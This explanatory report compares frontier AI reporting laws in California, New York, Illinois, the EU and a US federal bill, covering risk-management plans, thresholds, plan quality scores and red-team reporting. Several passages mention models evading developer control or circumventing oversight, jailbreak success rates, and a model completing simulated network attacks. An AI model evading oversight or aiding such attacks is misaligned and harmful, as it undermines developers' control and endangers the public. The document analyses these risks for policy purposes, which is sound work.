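# Reporting duties for frontier AI developers: what a risk-management plan must contain and how compliance is checked

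## Who must report, what do they file and who receives it?

Several governments now require companies that train the most powerful AI models, usually called frontier models, to write down how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to notify a public authority when something goes badly wrong. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted close copies that take effect in January 2027, the European Union has imposed comparable duties since August 2025, and a bill in the US Congress would create a federal version. Under all of these regimes, developers can normally decide to release a model without asking permission, but they must provide documents about the decision.

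"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. The California statute, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software and bad medical advice fall outside this definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the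 New York and Illinois definitions as virtually identical.

The EU covers a slightly different set of risks. Its Code of Practice, dated July 2025, shows developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. The Code covers weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

Governments want these reports because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Without reporting powers, a regulator sees only what a company chooses to publish about its training runs, test results and near misses. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, made the general case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, before any of the three state laws existed. They expected reporting to make risks more widely known, push careless developers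 towards better practice, and let policymakers see what they were regulating. As an example of policymakers lacking that knowledge, they cited early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models. Voluntary incident databases were not enough because they recorded harms from deployed systems but left out near misses. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had required some reports to the federal government. California's legislature later gave a similar reason for acting, saying that the major developers already published risk-management plans but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

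### The documents

The central document is the risk-management plan, which the US laws call a "frontier AI framework" and the EU Code calls a "Safety and Security Framework". It describes a company's general method for deciding whether a model could be dangerous and for responding if so. In California, a large developer must publish the plan on its website and comply with it, so a promise in the plan becomes a legal duty.

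A transparency report covers a single model. The developer publishes it before or at release, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all this into the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

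The California statute requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no such report. The internal-use summary covers part of that gap: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the authority a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

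A developer files an incident report after a critical safety incident, as the statute defines it. In California, the report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file one.

An outside auditor writes an audit report after examining the developer's records. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one. The federal bill would require a compliance audit to check whether the developer followed its own plan. The biggest companies would also need an adequacy assessment to determine whether the plan and its execution reduce risk enough.

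New York, Illinois and the federal bill also require a disclosure statement, which is closer to a company registration than to a safety document. It lists the large developer's names, addresses and owners, including holders of 5% or more if the company is private. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if ownership changes.

In California, developers must publish the plan and the transparency report, but the statute does not require them to file either separately with the state. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the authority and are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders can therefore read a company's commitments but will mostly not see the incident reports, apart from an annual summary with the names removed.

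### The regimes and their dates

| Regime | Status and dates | Who is covered | Who receives the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
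| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | European AI Office |
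| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill, not law; referred to House committees 23 July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, which she had negotiated with legislators, brought in California's thresholds, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are out of date.

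Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as starting in two waves. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and the disclosure statement all start in January 2027, and only the plan and the audit start in 2028. For a year, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarise assessments made under a plan that it does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a plan.

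In Europe the Code binds the companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign is still subject to the AI Act and must show the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, that it complies by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen note that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information.

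The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. It would also limit what states may require on the same subjects. The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action when last checked in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

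Somewhat surprisingly, California and Illinois have developers report to agencies that handle disasters, and New York has them report to the department that supervises banks and insurers. Kolt and colleagues thought a recipient needs the technical competence to understand the reports, the security to protect them, the authority to act on them, and independence. They called this capacity a new "muscle" for governments to build. Even after a statute names an office, it takes time to hire staff who can understand a biological-weapons assessment.

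### Who counts as large

In all five regimes, the first test for who must report is computing power. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. In the US laws, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers), so a developer can exceed the threshold by improving a model it already has. In California, starting a training run meant to exceed the threshold is enough to meet the test. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, the statute requires it to consider, among other things, how early developers can determine whether they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

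The extent of a company's duties then depends on its revenue. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $300 million a year.

Under California law, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, and it must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to produce a risk-management plan, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments or an internal-use summary. It will not need a plan under the New York and Illinois laws either, or an audit under the Illinois law. In the EU, the model is twenty times over the threshold, and low revenue does not exempt the company from the AI Act's safety requirements. So the company's only enforceable duty to assess and manage catastrophic risk may come from the EU, and only if it deploys the model there.

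Under the state test, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Our $300 million developer therefore counts as large if it is a subsidiary of a large technology group. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer at the start of 2028, however powerful its models are before then.

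The federal bill would sort the same company differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures size over the preceding 36 months, recalculated every month, and uses two tests that a developer must meet together:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | What the tier adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
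| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Plan, yearly compliance audit, internal-use summaries, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Adequacy assessment by a licensed outside body, with reports at least every six months |

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Our developer has earned $900 million over three years, far above the $50 million line, so its tier depends on its AI spending. If it spends $300 million a year on AI, its three-year total is $900 million and it stays in the bottom tier. If investors let it spend $400 million a year, the total is $1.2 billion and it becomes a large developer, which must publish a plan and pay for an audit. The three states would still class it as small.

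The spending test is a reasonable fix for a weakness in the state laws, which can miss a young company that spends investors' money on very capable models. But the bill also keeps a revenue test, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion on training and sells almost nothing would remain in the bottom tier. If it also kept its models in-house, it would have no release to write a transparency report about, and its only routine duty would be to report incidents. The bill's definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation, so money spent on making a model safer counts towards the threshold just as training does.

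The thresholds for the "very large" tier average about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year, which few companies anywhere reach. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican co-sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on a "handful of companies". The sponsors' discussion draft of June 2026 would have required outside assessment for more companies. Every large developer would have needed a licensed assessor, and "large" meant roughly what it means in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compared the draft with the state laws.

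These thresholds will become outdated, and the regimes differ in how they could be updated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. That would work well if huge training runs become routine and harmless. But if better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the Act to cover that company.

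## What must the risk-management plan contain?

A large developer's main duty is to publish a risk-management plan and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the plan must cover, and the developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The bill does not prescribe the approach, so two companies can comply with plans that offer very different amounts of protection.

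OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a convenient example because OpenAI wrote it specifically to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's California plan and as the public summary of its EU framework. It is about 20 pages long and is fairly specific on some of the ten subjects and vague on others.

### California's ten elements

A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It does not specify which parts of them it adopted, and describing its approach this way does not commit it to meeting either one.

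The plan must then define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how the developer tests for them. OpenAI uses three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Outsiders can therefore see what kind of ability worries the company, and against what baseline. But OpenAI gives no test scores for the tiers and decides by "holistic judgment", so even an outsider with all the test results couldn't work out which tier a model belongs in. OpenAI says it has sometimes taken the cautious step of treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

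Mitigations are the safeguards that a developer applies in response to those tests. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI firmly commits not to deploy the model until it has reduced the risk enough. However, it doesn't define "acceptable" or specify which safeguards go with which tier.

The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion, drawing on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. This helps investigators, who know that a written justification should exist. OpenAI doesn't specify in the plan who can overrule the advisers, and it refers readers to a different document for details of how it governs deployment.

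OpenAI's plan makes third-party assessment optional. The company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, but it could release its next model without consulting anyone outside and still comply with this provision. The transparency report for that model would have to disclose how far outsiders took part, though by then the release would already be under way.

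California also requires the plan to include criteria for updating it and for deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report. OpenAI will reassess its plan at least every 12 months, taking account of new laws, new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. For modified models, OpenAI lists events that would lead it to update its reports under EU law, such as further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, but it gives no separate rule for California.

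OpenAI is most concrete about the security of unreleased model weights. It commits to encryption, multi-party approval and logging, all of which an auditor could inspect. But outsiders don't learn how capable a thief these controls would stop.

The plan outlines how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents. The working definitions and severity levels are in an internal response plan that the company has not included, so readers cannot predict how OpenAI would classify a given event.

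The governance element covers the internal practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of the plan. OpenAI names the companies responsible for compliance in the United States and in Europe, and mentions legal and compliance reviews. It doesn't name an executive responsible for the whole plan. The plan also doesn't indicate how many people work on it or what they can stop.

California's tenth element is the catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally and, for risks from circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally". This seems narrower than the statute, which covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, and OpenAI does not identify the cases. The gap matters because a model used only internally also gets no transparency report.

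### What the federal bill and the EU Code change

Comparing the FRONTIER Act's nine elements with the EU Code's ten commitments is misleading. The bill copies most of California's list, splits the threshold element in two, and omits two elements. The EU commitments cover the whole process of managing risk, which a signatory sets out in its framework. New York's act is closer to California's, although Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed plans.

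| Subject | California | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | How the developer incorporates them | Much the same | The framework itself must be state of the art |
| Thresholds | Define and assess them | Same, as two elements | Risk tiers, plus criteria for accepting risk |
| Mitigations | Separate element | No separate element | Must keep risk acceptable |
| Decision to proceed | Release or extensive internal use | Release or any internal use | Development, release or use |
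| Weight security | Unreleased weights, against insiders and outsiders | Nonpublic weights | Models and physical infrastructure |
| Governance | Practices to ensure the plan is carried out | Same | Responsibilities, resources and risk culture |
| Internal use | Separate element | No separate element | Part of the decision to proceed |

The U.S. House bill requires a developer to explain how it reviews "such mitigation" and how third parties test its effectiveness, but no element requires the developer to explain what the mitigation is. This looks like a drafting error. The bill's definition of a plan does include protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" risk, and a regulator could fill the gap. Still, a company could plausibly argue that it need not publish its safeguards. The bill would also limit what states may require, so California's fuller wording might not survive.

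The bill has no element on managing the risk from internal use, but its decision element covers any internal use. California's covers only "extensive" internal use and does not define "extensive".

The EU Code goes further than either US text in three ways. First, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the commitments, signatories must follow a structured process to identify each model's risks and develop scenarios of how each could cause harm. The US texts start from a fixed legal definition of catastrophic risk and do not require a developer to look beyond it. Second, signatories must decide whether to continue developing a model, so in principle a bad test result can stop training as well as release. Third, they must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator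 Risk Governance* (2025) lists these responsibilities as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

Estimated timelines to higher risk tiers are a smaller EU addition that might prove informative. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, includes a section for them in its template framework, which is based mainly on the Code. A regulator who knows that a company expects to reach its next tier within six months can prepare for it. Neither US text requires such a forecast.

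### Describing safety and achieving it

California's legislators knew that they were not setting a required level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final committee hearing, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The committee called this a "very light-touch approach" and contrasted it with SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The legislature was similarly modest in the statute's findings, where it said that it intended to create more transparency and that safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

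A developer could publish a plan to release any model that its chief executive considers worth the risk. If the plan covers all ten subjects and the chief executive does approve each release, it is hard to see what the developer has violated. A prosecutor could argue that the document contains no real "protocols" to mitigate risk and so does not meet the statutory definition of a plan. That argument might succeed if the plan had no real protocols, but it would not succeed if the protocols were merely weak.

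The EU Code closes part of this gap by requiring risk acceptance criteria. A signatory must specify in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, apply that test to each model, and use the result to decide whether to go ahead. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the risk tiers must be measurable but that each provider chooses its own acceptable level. So the EU, too, leaves the level of safety to companies, though it requires them to set one and write it down.

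The Code does put some pressure on signatories to raise their standards. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most companies begin to use a better test, a signatory that keeps the old one would have to justify doing so. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's plan inadequate.

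The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on regulation. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for plans, covering each of the nine elements, and would have to review them every year. Developers would not have to publish their plans until at least a year after enactment, so they would have about six months to adapt if the rules arrived on time. The bill would allow strict requirements, such as a numerical limit on how much a model may help a novice, or trivial ones, such as a rule that every plan have a section headed "Thresholds".

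The bill also defines adequate safety, and licensed assessors would apply this definition to the very largest developers. Mitigation must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a real but loose standard, since a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a considerable risk.

### A vague promise and a checkable one

How much the duty to follow a plan is worth depends on how the developer words it. Imagine a developer that wants to include a commitment about biological weapons. It could write:

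> We will apply enhanced safeguards before releasing any model that our evaluations show could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

Or it could write:

> Before each release, we will give 100 biology undergraduates a written planning test, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If the group with the model scores at least 10 percentage points higher on average, we will not release the model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards.

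Now suppose the students with the model score 15 points higher. The developer adds a new filter and releases the model on 1 March, and the outside team starts work on 10 March.

| Fact | Under the vague promise | Under the checkable promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model group scored 15 points higher | Proves nothing: 15 points may not be "meaningful" | Triggers the duty to wait |
| Outside testing began nine days after release | Irrelevant | Together with the score, proves a breach |
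| The developer added a filter | Probably satisfies "enhanced safeguards" | Irrelevant |
| Alternatively, the developer never ran the test | No breach, because no evaluation showed anything | A breach in itself |

An auditor can prove a breach of the checkable promise with the score sheet, the release date and the outside team's start date, without an opinion about biology. A prosecutor trying to prove a breach of the vague promise would need something like an internal memo in which staff concluded that the help was meaningful, plus evidence that the company added no safeguards. A vague promise is enforceable in extreme cases, but the proof depends on what people in the company thought, and the company controls most of that evidence.

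The checkable version isn't necessarily safer. Ten points might be the wrong threshold, a written test might predict little about what people can do in a laboratory, and a cynical developer could set the threshold at 40 points, knowing its models would never reach it. But outsiders can at least see the threshold and argue that it is too high.

### How specific are the plans that companies have written?

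The most detailed evidence comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the plans of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the plan did not mention to 100% for one it fulfilled to the highest standard. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

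The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 (an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A hypothetical company that copied the best provision on every criterion from any of the plans would score 51%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

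| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The ceiling for analysing risks is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's score, but one criterion in that area is describing how secure a model must be at each capability level, and on that G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%. Copying G42's provision should have raised the ceiling. If so, the overall 51% is also too low.

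Some of the lowest scores were on basics. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none expressed this as a probability combined with a severity. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because most companies described research they hoped to do. Only Anthropic had documented something close to a dedicated executive risk officer. Plans did better on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with nine of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

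The study measures well how much an outsider can establish from a plan, which is the quality that matters most under a law that binds companies to their own words. I would not read 34% as "a third as safe as it should be", because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. The researchers scored only what the plans contained, so a careful company with a terse plan would do badly. They checked whether a process was present, not whether it was any good. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's plan, which came third.

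The scores apply to plans as they stood in 2025, and some of those plans have since changed. Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. It removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published long explanations for the change. OpenAI's legal plan came out three months later, and the study does not cover it.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their plans while the study was under way, and Stelling and colleagues compared the versions. In February 2025 xAI had committed to external testing of its safeguards. By August that commitment was gone, and "may" had replaced "would" in several places. An earlier Google DeepMind plan had a threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024 rates. In the later version the comparison is with "historical rates" and the number has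 disappeared. This is the checkable promise turning into the vague one. The companies may have kept the same practices internally, but nobody outside can tell.

### Should the law allow plans to be this flexible?

The best reason for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks well. If California had written a particular biology test into law in 2025, developers might still be running it long after it had stopped being informative. The science is also uneven, so a single required method would suit some risks and not others. OpenAI's plan, for example, has tiers for cyberattacks but none for harmful manipulation, which the company thinks it can address better by monitoring use after release. The company also notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

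A detailed rule written for a developer that runs its model on its own servers would also make little sense for one that publishes the weights, because only the first can monitor users and block them. Some critics argue that rigid commitments distort risk assessment, presumably because staff have a reason to avoid finding a high score if they know it will halt a release.

A developer can comply by promising little. In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own plan, but no penalty for writing an unambitious one. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to replace firm commitments ("will") with optional ones ("may").

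Some inconclusive evidence suggests that companies respond to this incentive. xAI and Google DeepMind made their revisions before the governor signed SB 53, so they were not responses to a law in force. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic both put their legal commitments in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal plan, it described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues chose to score its older policy because that was more comprehensive.

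Developers may also have an innocent reason to keep separate documents, because the law uses its own definitions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the legal plan has to cover risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But keeping the documents separate means that California probably cannot directly enforce some of OpenAI's more ambitious commitments. The state could still act if the company made materially false statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

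Both sides have a point. Uncertain science is a good reason not to give a number for acceptable risk, but it doesn't excuse a plan from saying who makes the final decision, how often the company runs its tests, or whether outsiders will check them. Banks and nuclear operators settled such questions long ago. The SaferAI scores also fit this view, since governance has the highest peer ceiling and by far the largest gap between that ceiling and the typical company. Legislators could require firm commitments on these questions without waiting for better tests.

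### Changing and redacting a plan

A developer can also drop a commitment by revising its plan. California requires large developers to review their plans at least once a year, but to update them only "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and it doesn't have to show that the new plan is as protective as the old one. For example, a company could lawfully delete a commitment to pause development if it explained why.

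The 30-day deadline means a developer could act on a weaker plan before publishing it. Suppose a developer weakens a threshold on 1 June, releases a model that would have failed the old threshold on 10 June, and publishes the new plan on 30 June. It has met the deadline, but on the day of the release the public plan still contained the old threshold. SB 53 does not specify which version binds the developer in the meantime. Requiring developers to publish a weaker plan before it takes effect would solve this with little extra work.

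As additional steps of its own, OpenAI will present material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company, and record the changes and reasons in a public changelog. The FRONTIER Act would keep the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for a justification. Unlike California's law, it defines a material modification as a significant change, including one in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages risk. The Under Secretary would write more detailed criteria. EU signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and notify the AI Office of them.

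Redactions limit what the public sees. In California, a developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send the full text to the state, so an official who suspects excessive redaction must first ask for it.

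The federal bill would handle this better, because the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. It would also add a new ground for redaction, protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This is sometimes sensible, since a detailed description of a filter helps people evade it. But a broad reading would let a company redact most of what it does to prevent a catastrophe. In the EU, the public sees only a summary of the framework, and only where the Code requires one, while the AI Office deals with the framework itself.

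## What must be reported about red-team tests?

A plan commits a developer to testing its models, but the results appear only in the reports on individual models. People use the term "red-team test" for two measurements. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform tasks such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through laboratory work when it is at its best, usually with its safeguards switched off. A safeguard test measures how often people can get the model to do such things with its safeguards on.

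OpenAI has reported both kinds of result for its model GPT-6 Astra. According to SecurityWeek, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreaks (attempts to get around its restrictions), up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ExploitBench score indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy, while the jailbreak figure indicates how well OpenAI protects the public version. Even with 91.5% of jailbreaks declined, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one through, if attempts were independent and OpenAI didn't ban the person first.

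### What each regime demands

California's transparency report need only summarise the risk assessments and other steps that a large developer took under its own plan. If the plan doesn't call for testing a particular ability, there is no result to summarise. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) doesn't define "summary" or require any detail about how the developer ran a test. A sentence reporting that the model stayed below the company's biology threshold would probably be enough.

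In California, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore have outsiders test a model for months before it must publish a transparency report. This exemption seems right, since without it the law would discourage early outside testing.

A developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act would require no more than California does. The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require information about "each assessment" and its results, which sounds like more than a summary, but it then refers to this information as "summaries". The information would have to be machine-readable, which would help people compare companies, but only on the details that companies include. The bill would also prohibit a developer from knowingly conveying a false impression in the report. This might cover a company that reported finding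 no dangerous capability when it knew it had barely looked for any.

The EU's equivalent is the Model Report, which signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) send to the AI Office. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Signatories must explain how they ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a high-level summary.

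The Code also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests that look for abilities nobody predicted. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should give their evaluators enough computing power and staff, versions of the model with minimal guardrails where security permits, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. Independent outside evaluators must also take part unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the signatory could not secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, an exception noted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A signatory that does not use outside evaluators must justify the omission in the Model Report.

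The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory must send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. This report need not include the test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees any of them.

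The revoked US executive order of 2023 had also demanded red-team results, tied to guidance that NIST had yet to write.

### Seven details that make a result readable

To judge a test result, outsiders need to know who ran the test, which version of the model they used, and whether its safeguards were on. They also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability being tested, how many attempts they made, what they compared the result with, and what score would have counted as dangerous. The regimes differ greatly in how many of these details they require.

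| Detail | California | FRONTIER Act | EU Model Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Only the model being released | Only the model being released | Scores compared across versions |
| Safeguards on or off | Not required | Not required | Risk with safeguards compared with risk when fully drawn out |
| Effort | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Number of attempts | Not required | Not required | Not named, but part of how the evaluation was run |
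| Comparison group | Not required | Not required | Human baselines, where applicable |
| Threshold | In the plan | In the plan | Reasons why the risk is acceptable |
| Who ran the test | Extent of outside involvement | Extent of outside involvement | Outside evaluators' reports, access and resources |

The version tested matters because developers keep training their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of the same model, called a checkpoint, completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance could easily produce that difference over ten attempts. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system,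 that no earlier model had passed, and chance is a less likely explanation for that result.

The FRONTIER Act might not require a new report after an improvement like this. It requires one for a new model or a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Further training that makes the model more capable but leaves the product unchanged does not obviously qualify. The Under Secretary would have to write more detailed criteria, which could cover such training.

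Effort matters because a model may need good prompts, extra tools or a lot of computing time before it shows what it can do. Evaluators call drawing out an ability "elicitation". The Code requires elicitation that matches what a plausible misuser could manage, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning and additional computing time among the methods. The AI Security Institute's results for "The Last Ones" are a good example of how to report this effort. The institute plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processed and wrote, up to 100 million, and gives the number of runs behind each line.

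Scoring rules can also mislead. Some results use "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts would score about 67% on that measure, so a report that gives only one of these numbers without naming the rule could make the same model look weak or strong.

### Why 20 failures prove little

Suppose a developer has a model try to break into a simulated network 20 times, and it fails every time. The developer reports that it found no dangerous capability.

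If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a developer sees no successes in 20 attempts, the model might still succeed about 14% of the time. Even at a true rate of 10%, the developer would have a 12% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

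| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

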